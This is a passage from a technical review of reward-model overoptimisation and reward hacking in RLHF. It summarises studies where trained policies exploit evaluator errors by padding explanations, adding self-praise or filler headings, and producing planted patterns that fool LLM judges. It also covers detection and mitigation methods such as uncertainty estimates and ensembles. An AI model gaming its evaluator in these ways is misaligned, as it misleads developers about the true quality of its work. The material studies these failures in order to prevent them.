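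That last result is only limited reassurance, because confidence here depends on the gap between two scores. Two badly damaged responses could both score high and still produce low confidence if their scores were close. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original preference labels remain valid for such text, and they don't claim that random word changes resemble any real shift. A policy in training usually keeps writing fluent text, so the overconfidence after slight damage is probably the more relevant finding.

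Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy and confidence less than LeVine and colleagues expected. If a reward model's score depends so little on the prompt, it depends largely on the response alone, which would help to explain how an off-topic reply can score well. The study used one small reward model and one dataset, so its figures are little guide to the size of the effect in current models. The researchers also tried a simple detector of unfamiliar inputs, called the energy score.

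Hong and colleagues found the same contrast between prompts and responses in more recent models. They trained reward models on 51,200 prompts with responses from 17 language models. As the gold score they used ArmoRM, another open reward model. They then tested on new prompts, on responses from four new language models, and on both together. For the tests with several responses per prompt they report a rank correlation, Kendall's τ. Leaving ties aside, $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the right order, which puts all four tests on one scale. These are the results for two reward models with 3 billion parameters, with standard training and with a modification that Hong and colleagues propose:

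| Test inputs | Qwen2.5, standard | Qwen2.5, modified | Llama-3.2, standard | Llama-3.2, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar prompts and sources | 85.0% | 85.4% | 84.8% | 84.9% |
| New prompts | 85.3% | 86.0% | 84.0% | 85.1% |
| New response sources | 79.6% | 80.0% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Both new | 79.4% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 81.5% |

New prompts made almost no difference, while responses from new sources lowered performance by about four to five points under standard training. A developer who tests a reward model on new prompts but takes the responses from the same language models would miss nearly all of this drop.

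### Do growing internal values cause the errors?

Hong and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the size of a reward model's internal values. The score is the product of a final weight vector $W$ and the hidden state $h$, the list of numbers that the language model computes from the prompt and response:

$$r(x,y)=\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h(x,y)\rVert\cos\psi$$

Here $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is a vector's norm, or length. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the gap grows, even after the model has ranked a pair correctly. Widening the gap from 3 to 6 cuts the loss from 0.049 to 0.002. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the norm of $W$ stayed close to its starting value of 1, and the gap grew because the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses moved further apart, and their norms became more variable. On new inputs these norms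 fell in a different range, which changes the scores for reasons unrelated to quality.

Their modification, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty equal to a small coefficient $\lambda$ times the square of the average score in each training batch. It made the norms less variable on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In the table above, however, it improves accuracy on new response sources by at most one point, and most of the drop remains.

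The evidence for this explanation is mixed. A variant of the loss that pushes the scores further apart did worse than standard training on every test, as the explanation predicts. A variant that stops rewarding the gap between scores once it reaches a fixed size helped the two smaller Llama models on new sources but not the Qwen models. Dividing out the size of the scores gave the worst results, so their size must also carry useful information.

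The method may work, but probably not for quite the reason Hong and colleagues give. They write that its penalty pushes each score back in proportion to that score's own size, which would restrain outliers. But the penalty is the square of the batch's average score, so its gradient pushes every score equally, in proportion to that average. A batch with scores of 10 and −10 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty.

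Its benefits in reinforcement learning are clearer. With a standard 3-billion-parameter reward model, the policy's gold score stopped improving halfway through training, but with the modified one it kept rising. In a larger test, Hong and colleagues compared a modified 8-billion-parameter reward model with a released model trained on the same preference data. The policy trained with the modified model won 9.02% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a length-adjusted benchmark judged by GPT-4, while the policy trained with the released model won 8.41%. The reported 7% gain is relative, equivalent to 0.6 percentage points. The modified model's policy also wrote responses 39% shorter, which suggests that its reward model overrated length less.

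On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the modification raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones. The released model ranked 47.8% of the hard pairs correctly, no better than guessing, and 88.4% of the easy ones. With the strongest penalty, these figures became 55.7% and 81.9%, and the overall score stayed at 70%. This can still be worthwhile. Hong and colleagues cite the benchmark's creators, who found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicted how well the resulting policy performed and that accuracy on easy pairs barely predicted it.

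### A small test error can permit a large loss

Developers usually summarise a reward model by its accuracy on a held-out test set, meaning the share of new pairs that it ranks correctly. Every pair counts equally in that figure, but optimisation gives the most weight to the highest-scoring outputs. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact formula for the effect. If a policy reaches the best possible balance between the proxy score $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, its average gold score $g$ changes by

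$$\Delta g=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left(g,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}\right)$$

The covariance is over the starting policy's outputs. The fraction is the factor by which optimisation multiplies an output's probability. Quality improves if the outputs with large factors tend to be good, and a few outputs can have factors so large that they determine the result.

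Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs have a gold score of 0, and the evaluator scores them correctly. The other 0.1% have a gold score of −1, but the evaluator gives them 1. The evaluator's average error across all these outputs is only 0.002, and it misranks only the 0.2% of random pairs that contain one output of each kind. But after optimisation at $\beta=0.1$, the bad outputs make up 96% of the policy's outputs, and the average gold score falls from almost 0 to −0.96.

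At a fixed strength of optimisation, a rarer error is safer, but stronger optimisation can cancel that benefit. If one output in a million were bad, the policy would produce such outputs about 2% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ but 99.8% of the time at the stronger setting of $\beta=0.05$. An average test error above zero, however small, therefore cannot guarantee low regret at every strength. Regret is the policy's shortfall from the best achievable gold score.

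Test error does provide some guarantee when optimisation is weak. Best-of-$n$ makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as under the starting policy, so the average error of its selected outputs is at most $n$ times the starting policy's average error. In the 1-in-1,000 example, this limits the average error of best-of-16 to 0.032. With a KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ and scores between 0 and 1, the multiplier is about 22,000 and the limit is 44, which is useless because no error in the example exceeds 2.

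In Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, PPO and GRPO gained considerably less reward than this theoretical maximum at the same KL divergence. Their formula also lets developers estimate the change in gold score before training, using only the starting policy's outputs, although a sample of those outputs can miss the rare bad ones.

Even the guarantee for best-of-16 requires test outputs from the policy that the developer intends to optimise. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that benchmarks generally use outputs from other sources, so their accuracy figures can mislead when the policy writes differently. The paper also shows that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly but give nearly equal scores to all those the policy is likely to produce. Training then becomes very slow, and a less accurate model with wider gaps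 between its scores may improve the policy faster. This problem is unrelated to unfamiliar inputs, but it is another reason why the most accurate reward model on a benchmark may not produce the best policy.

A developer can get a more relevant figure by collecting gold scores for the current policy's outputs, particularly those the evaluator scores highest. These scores cost money to collect, and they become less relevant as further training changes the policy.

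## What happens when an evaluator is optimised against

In 2022 Gao and colleagues measured when optimisation starts to lower quality, using the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the measure of quality. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised the policy against each proxy and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

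### The 2022 curves

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain over the starting policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how fast the improvement fades; both differ between methods. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at 2 nats, roughly the best of 19 samples, the gain would be gone at 8 nats, roughly the best of 8,100. The reinforcement learning curve declines more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak.

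Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. But a quadratic in $d$, the best-of-n form, fitted those results about equally well.

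Larger proxies led to better gold scores. In reinforcement learning, the initial gain was about the same for every proxy size, but it faded more slowly with a larger proxy. More data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but four times as much new data helped substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

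Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence that the developer allows. In their theoretical model, comparisons carry no information about responses that do not appear in them, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of the responses it has data on. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\log M$, which doubles the useful KL divergence but raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons closely, with an R² of 97 to 99%.

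Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping early would. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, so the proxy overstated quality by more. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings.

### Rubrics and LLM judges

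Rubrics have since extended reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks such as medical advice. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt. An LLM judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter policy this way, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on a separate benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the responses. They used the grade from Sonnet, a stronger judge that costs at least 20 times as much, as the gold score.

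In the medical run, the gold and proxy scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The gold score then fell, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the training judge's proxy score climbed to 72%. In a run on science questions, the gold score fell further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

By step 600 of the medical run, the training judge gave credit that the stronger judge would have withheld on 41.5% of the criteria. The reverse happened on only 2.5%. Late responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science response reached the length limit. This looks like reward hacking, which means earning a high score through an evaluator's errors.

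The gold judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that if it were too strict by a fixed amount, it would lower the whole gold curve without bending it downwards. But if it became stricter about the kind of response the policy was learning to write, it could produce the same bend. The templates and truncated answers make that explanation less likely but don't rule it out.

### Biases planted in a judge

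In such a run, nobody knows in advance which of the judge's errors the policy will exploit. So in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known error. One judge scored responses against the rubric, and another added 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The first judge's score served as the measure of quality. The experiments covered four features and two tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter policy.

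The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. To explain this variation, Wang and colleagues compared how often the feature appeared in good and poor responses during the first 60 steps. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both, and a lower ratio means it was less common in good responses.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio, first 60 steps | Onset (step) |
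|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Particular format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, a lower ratio went with a later onset, but six runs are too few to establish this firmly. When a feature tends to accompany good answers, the ordinary reward for quality also reinforces it. In the other two settings, Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus.

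The damage could be large. On the health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

### Optimistic verifiers

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which the true score can be calculated exactly. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a computer can work out which features matter in each. The true score rewards explanations that cite those features and no others.

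The policy improved from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on new decision programs when trained on the true score. Arunkumar and colleagues then replaced the true score with faulty versions. One checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always passes this test, so the policy learned to add unnecessary features. Its score on the faulty version reached 0.940, while its true score fell to 0.667.

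Other faults had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision gave every response in the group the same reward on 137 of 150 steps, so the policy learned almost nothing. Random errors in reading which features an explanation cited did little damage at 5% but considerable damage at 15%. An LLM judge's average scores were initially well above the true ones, but the policy still reached 0.865. GRPO cancels any excess that a whole group shares, and the judge mostly ranked explanations correctly.

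Before any training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested the verifiers on explanations they had constructed, some of them padded. They measured the selection error, which is the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, and whether its scores were too high or too low on average. In the original runs, the later loss of true score was roughly

$$\text{damage}\approx\beta\,s\,u$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ the share of training steps on which rewards differed within a group. The coefficient $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. An optimistic error rewards something bad that the policy can learn to do, whereas a pessimistic one mostly wastes the reward that good behaviour should have earned.

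The verifier that rewarded padding lowered the policy's true score by about 0.22 points in the original runs, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 in ten runs with other software and settings. Optimistic errors again did more damage than pessimistic ones, but the uncertainty range included no difference. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend erring towards strictness, although Yue and Vance's experiment with former states showed that a judge that rejects correct answers can teach a policy to refuse.

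### Predicting the first exploit

An audit can show which bad outputs an evaluator accepts, but a policy cannot exploit a flaw until it produces an output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times \text{FAR}$$

$N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in their runs), $p$ is the share of the starting policy's responses that contain a given pattern, and FAR is the judge's false-acceptance rate for that pattern. Exposure is therefore the expected number of times per step that the judge rewards the pattern at the start of training.

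Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems with GRPO for 300 steps, using an LLM judge that could see the correct answer. A hidden program checked the final answers and supplied the gold score. They studied 14 known patterns of response that contained no real mathematical work. The untrained policy produced these in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they planted the patterns in a short round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the fine-tuning examples. They rotated these percentages among the patterns between runs, so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how easily it fooled the judge.

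The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which covered seven judges. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest false-acceptance rate in six of these runs and was the policy's most frequent pattern in two. In five, neither was true.

Lyu and colleagues then recorded predictions before ten more runs. In four, they blocked one pattern with a rule. In the other six, they planted only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose the pairs so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors.

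| Runs | With exploitation | Exposure correct | False-acceptance rate correct | Frequency correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

One of the two-pattern runs shows how the factors trade off. The policy produced one pattern in 2.1% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy produced the other in only 0.6% of its responses, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time. The more frequent pattern had the higher exposure, 3.3 compared with 1.4, and the policy exploited it first, at step 60.

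The number of steps before onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure. In the main runs, each exploited pattern had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times by onset, and no pattern with an initial exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps. Even if the judge had accepted all 19 of the untrained policy's cases, their combined exposure would have been below 0.03. Extrapolating the fitted relationship to an exposure that low puts onset at around 11,000 steps, though this is well outside the range of the data.

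A judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though that judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, averaged over right and wrong ones. It exploited a less accurate judge, at 93.3%, in only one of three.

### Why only hard problems?

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 main runs with planted patterns and hard problems, but in none of those with easy problems. Before training, the model solved 16.6% of the hard problems and 76.1% of the easy ones. The judges accepted the patterns equally often in both groups, so the difference must come from how training used the rewards.

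On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially accepted about a fifth of responses, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted almost two-thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time therefore does much better than the average response on hard problems but slightly worse on easy ones. Training on easy problems would tend to make the pattern less common, however often the policy produced it at the start. The two groups of problems came partly from different sources, which could account for some of the difference.

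GRPO's comparison within each group also explains why a different pattern sometimes took over later. Once the first exploit fills most of each group, the group's average reward rises, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can become more common. In all six runs with a later takeover, the new pattern had a higher false-acceptance rate than the first. Exposure measured before training does not predict these takeovers. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that had come first in two of the main runs, the policy still exploited another one, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

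These results come from one small policy and 14 patterns that the researchers already knew. In the main runs, the planted text made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. Runs with more planted text led to exploitation more often, but that trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Some newer judges also resist most of the patterns. A recent 35-billion-parameter judge accepted essentially one pattern, and a recent 27-billion-parameter judge accepted none more than 1.5% of the time.

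### Restraining the optimiser

Early stopping is the simplest defence if developers can measure the gold score often enough. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, stopping at the peak would have kept a gold score of 31.2%. They also tried dropping a random subset of the rubric's criteria from the reward at each step, which slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Late in medical training, the gold score averaged 30.1% with this method and 28.2% without it. On science questions, the averages were 57.4% and 50.4%, but the run without the method had peaked at 67.5%.

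Some of the gains may also be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues ran nearly every configuration only once. They repeated one, a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with half the criteria dropped. The two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, while the run without dropout averaged 23.2%.

A developer without regular gold scores might use the training logs to find when hacking began. Wang and colleagues built an LLM agent to do this from only the prompts, responses, rubrics and proxy scores. Its best version misjudged the onset by 20 steps on average. All six runs in that comparison contained hacking, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would report hacking in a run that had none.

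Another approach changes where the policy settles. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), training maximises

$$J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for the policy's parameters, $J$ is its average proxy score, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty steers training away from places where a small change in the policy changes the score sharply. The reasoning is that responses with nearly the same meaning should be about equally good. If their proxy scores differ greatly, at least one of those scores must be wrong.

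Ackermann and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The reward came either from rules that checked the answer and its format or from a 1.5-billion-parameter LLM judge that saw the correct answer. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
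| Rules | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| LLM judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| LLM judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy lost almost all its ability to solve the problems when it was trained against the LLM judge without a penalty. A KL penalty prevented most of this loss and the gradient penalty did better, but replacing the judge with a rule-based reward worked better than either penalty, even with no penalty applied.

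The benefit of the KL penalty here need not contradict Gao and colleagues. If the penalty works like early stopping, a run with it should finish ahead of one that trains far past its peak. But in a separate experiment on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues stopped all the runs early, and a KL penalty still raised a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 44.2% to 52.8%, while the gradient penalty raised it to 59.2%. So a KL penalty can sometimes do more than early stopping, and its value probably depends on the training set-up.

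The theory behind the gradient penalty assumes continuous actions rather than text. The method could also favour a broad region where the evaluator is consistently wrong, which Ackermann and colleagues raise as a possibility but did not observe. A judge that adds the same bonus to every self-praising answer might create such a region.

### Unfamiliar outputs or known errors?

Optimisation can increase an evaluator's errors in two ways. Sort the outputs into kinds, and let $p_k$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are of kind $k$ and $e_k$ the share of that kind that the evaluator falsely accepts. The overall share of false acceptances is then

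$$\sum_k p_k\,e_k$$

Training a policy against an evaluator may make a kind of input on which the evaluator's error rate is known more common, or it may lead the policy to produce kinds of input on which nobody has measured that rate. Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs directly defends only against the second problem.

Several of these failures did not require unfamiliar outputs. Wang and colleagues' judge gave the same bonus at the first step as at the last. In Arunkumar and colleagues' task, the faulty formula never changed, and the policy already cited five or six features on average before it learned to cite more. The policies found more ways to benefit from the same rules. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably not have flagged the early padded explanations.

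Lyu and colleagues' patterns are a mixed case. The judges' false-acceptance rates in the first ten steps of training were close to those in the audit, so the error could be measured in advance, and training made it common. But the patterns were also very rare and quite unlike the answers the judges graded accurately. Simple rules could separate the known patterns from ordinary work, flagging none of 12,500 reference solutions, so a general detector might have caught the patterns without anyone listing them first. Once an audit has found such a pattern, though, a developer can reject it and does not need to abstain.

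For the ordinary runs, it is unknown how much of the evaluator's error came from unfamiliar responses and how much from ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on the starting policy's responses, so the later fall in quality is consistent with unfamiliarity, but they did not measure error rates for different kinds of response. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the gap between the two judges was already 29 points before it widened to 44. If much of that early gap was error rather than a difference in strictness, the training judge scored even ordinary answers too highly.

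The controlled studies probably overstate the share of known errors, because researchers can only plant or track flaws they have already thought of. The studies show that a known error is enough to cause overoptimisation, but not that known errors cause most of it. They also show that an exploit becomes common. If developers kept updating a detector's baseline for normal outputs from the policy's recent outputs, the detector would come to treat a successful exploit as familiar.

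## Detecting that an input is unfamiliar

An evaluator that abstains needs a signal, meaning a number that tends to be high when its score for an input is unreliable. Measuring the error directly would require the gold score, so developers look for signs of unfamiliarity in the evaluator's scores, in its internal features, or in the disagreement between several evaluators. Choosing the threshold above which the evaluator abstains is a separate problem.

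### Missing data or divided opinion?

A reward model can give two responses equal scores because annotators who compared similar responses were evenly split, or because it has no relevant data and the scores are equal by accident. Uncertainty from a lack of data is called epistemic, and uncertainty from variation in people's judgements is called aleatoric. Collecting more comparisons reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

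Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, use a standard formula to separate the two. Let $Y$ be 1 if an annotator prefers response A and 0 otherwise, and let $\theta$ stand for any reward model that fits the training data well. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\theta]\big)+\mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid\theta]\big)$$

where the first term is epistemic and the second aleatoric. Suppose that every well-fitting model puts the chance of A winning at 50%. The epistemic term is then 0 and the aleatoric term 0.25. If half the models say 95% and the other half 5%, the average prediction is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but 0.20 of it is now epistemic.

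When the models all give a probability of 50%, equal scores are correct and the evaluator has no reason to abstain. It should abstain when half the models give 95% and the other half give 5%, and more comparisons would show which half is right. A single reward model gives 50% in both cases, so a rule that abstains on close calls would treat them the same.

Some reward models also predict an aleatoric variance for each score, which they learn from the noise in the labels. An evaluator that used this variance to decide when to abstain would decline to score matters of taste however much training data it had, and might still score an input unlike anything in that data.

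### Energy

The energy score is almost free, because it uses only numbers that the evaluator has already computed. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed it for image classifiers in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). If a classifier gives class $k$ the score $f_k(x)$, the energy is

$$E(x)=-T\log\sum_k\exp\left(\frac{f_k(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $T$ is a constant, often set to 1. Training tends to raise the correct class's score on familiar inputs, which lowers their energy, so a detector flags inputs with high energy. Unlike a probability, energy depends on the size of the scores as well as the gaps between them. Two classes with scores of 5 and 4 give the leading class a probability of 73%, as do scores of 1 and 0, but the energy is −5.3 for the higher pair and −1.3 for the lower one.

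Energy can fail the way confidence did in Hein and colleagues' analysis. If the leading class's score keeps growing far from the training data, the energy keeps falling, so a very distant input looks more familiar than the training examples.

LeVine and colleagues adapted the energy score to reward models, where it has a further weakness. For a single response and $T=1$, the energy is just the negative of the reward. A detector based on it would flag low-scoring responses and pass high-scoring ones, so it would not protect against outputs that the evaluator overrates. Computing the energy over a pair of responses helps little, because the higher score dominates the sum. Energy also depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, since adding 3 to both scores in a pair lowers the energy by 3 without changing the predicted preference. An LLM judge that chooses between verdicts such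 as True and False is closer to the classifiers that Liu and colleagues designed the method for.

### Distance in feature space

A reward model's final layer computes the score from the hidden state, also called an embedding. A detector can compare a new input's embedding with those of the training examples. The simplest method finds the nearest training example, much as ACTA does with marked exam answers, but it has to store the examples and search them for every new input.

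Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, summarise all the training embeddings $e_i$ in one matrix and use it to compute the uncertainty $U$ of a new embedding $e$:

$$M=\lambda I+\sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}\qquad U=b\sqrt{e^{\top}M^{-1}e}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the matrix invertible, and $b$ sets the scale. $U$ is large when the embedding points in a direction that the training embeddings rarely cover. For example, if $M$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 10,000 and 1, an embedding of (1, 0) has an uncertainty of $0.01b$, and an embedding of (0, 1) has an uncertainty of $b$.

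Developers can invert the matrix once, after which each response takes roughly $d^2$ multiplications, where $d$ is the length of the embedding. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with $d=4{,}096$, that is about 17 million, while the model performs several billion for every token it processes. The method also works with an already trained reward model.

To test the signal, Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Uncertainty generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. It tracked the gap about as well as disagreement among three 7-billion-parameter reward models did, and much better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models, which correlated negatively with the gap on summaries. Some of the positive correlation may arise only because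 both the gap and the uncertainty grew during training. To be useful for abstention, the signal has to separate reliable scores from unreliable ones at the same stage of training.

Zhang and colleagues derive $U$ from a bound on the reward model's error, assuming an infinitely wide network and leaving out a constant term. $U$ does not measure how close an input is to the nearest training example, although it resembles a distance. It is zero for an embedding of all zeros, even if every training example is far away. In the two-feature example, $U$ is no higher for (100, 0) than for (0, 1).

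An earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), also tests a Gaussian process, which does use distance. It treats two embeddings as similar to the degree

$$k(e,e')=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert e-e'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

where $l$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Uncertainty is low near the stored examples, of which the experiments used 2,000, and rises to a fixed maximum far from all of them. On assistant dialogues this signal performed about as well as $U$. On summaries, however, it rose considerably between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold scores still agreed. The policy may well have been writing new kinds of summary, but the reward model was still scoring them accurately.

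### Uncertain final weights

A Bayesian version of the same idea treats the weights of the reward model's final layer as uncertain. It begins with a normal distribution over the weights and narrows it using the comparisons. In the form that *RewardUQ* tests, the resulting uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum (z^+-z^-)(z^+-z^-)^{\top}$$

where $z$ is the new response's embedding, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair. The cost is about the same as for $U$. The formulas differ in that $H$ adds up the differences between paired responses, whereas $M$ adds up the responses themselves.

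The difference matters because comparing two responses gives no information about a feature they share. If every training response is in English, the comparisons cannot show how much weight to give to being in English. That feature would still appear thoroughly covered under $M$, while its weight remains uncertain under $H$.

Both methods take the embeddings as given, so they cannot detect a problem that the embeddings do not represent. If the reward model gives a trick almost the same embedding as a good answer, the two will get almost the same score and uncertainty.

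### Ensembles and shared errors

Early work on reward models mostly measured uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models that score the same response. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data. They scored each response by either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a multiple of the variance. With best-of-n sampling, neither rule led to overoptimisation at up to 12,500 samples, even when 25% of the training labels were deliberately wrong. The plain average did lead to overoptimisation with the noisy labels.

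In reinforcement learning, the two conservative rules reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it entirely also required a small KL penalty. Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent it with a single reward model, and that larger penalty considerably lowered the gold score.

Training and running an ensemble of five takes about five times as much compute as one model of the same size, unless the members share most of their parameters. The members' scores also need a common zero point, because otherwise their scores for a response could differ even when they rank all responses identically. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this with a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair.

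Their results were less encouraging than Coste and colleagues'. Ensembles improved on single reward models, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the output selected by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's output 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. But the policies still learned to exploit errors that the members shared. In the assistant preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were in list format. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share was about 50%, and it rose just as far when the policy was trained against three of the five members individually. Summaries also doubled in length.

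Disagreement between ensemble members reveals only the errors that differ between them. Suppose each member's error has a shared part with variance 0.9 and a separate part with variance 0.1. With five members, the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.32 around their average, but the average is typically wrong by about 0.96. Adding members would make the estimate of the standard deviation more precise but leave the shared error undetected.

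Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier evidence that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between classes but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy under optimisation can move into regions where every ensemble member extends a trend from the training data in the same wrong direction. The researchers suggest that other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including dropout, could fail in the same way. Dropout imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one model.

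### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks that share one language model's embeddings
- an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a shared language model
- dropout, repeated 20 times in a language model trained directly on preferences
- the Bayesian final layer.

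Each method gives a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which together form an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$. A prediction about two responses counts as confident if their intervals do not overlap. To rank the methods, Yang, Stante and colleagues reward confident correct predictions and penalise confident wrong ones:

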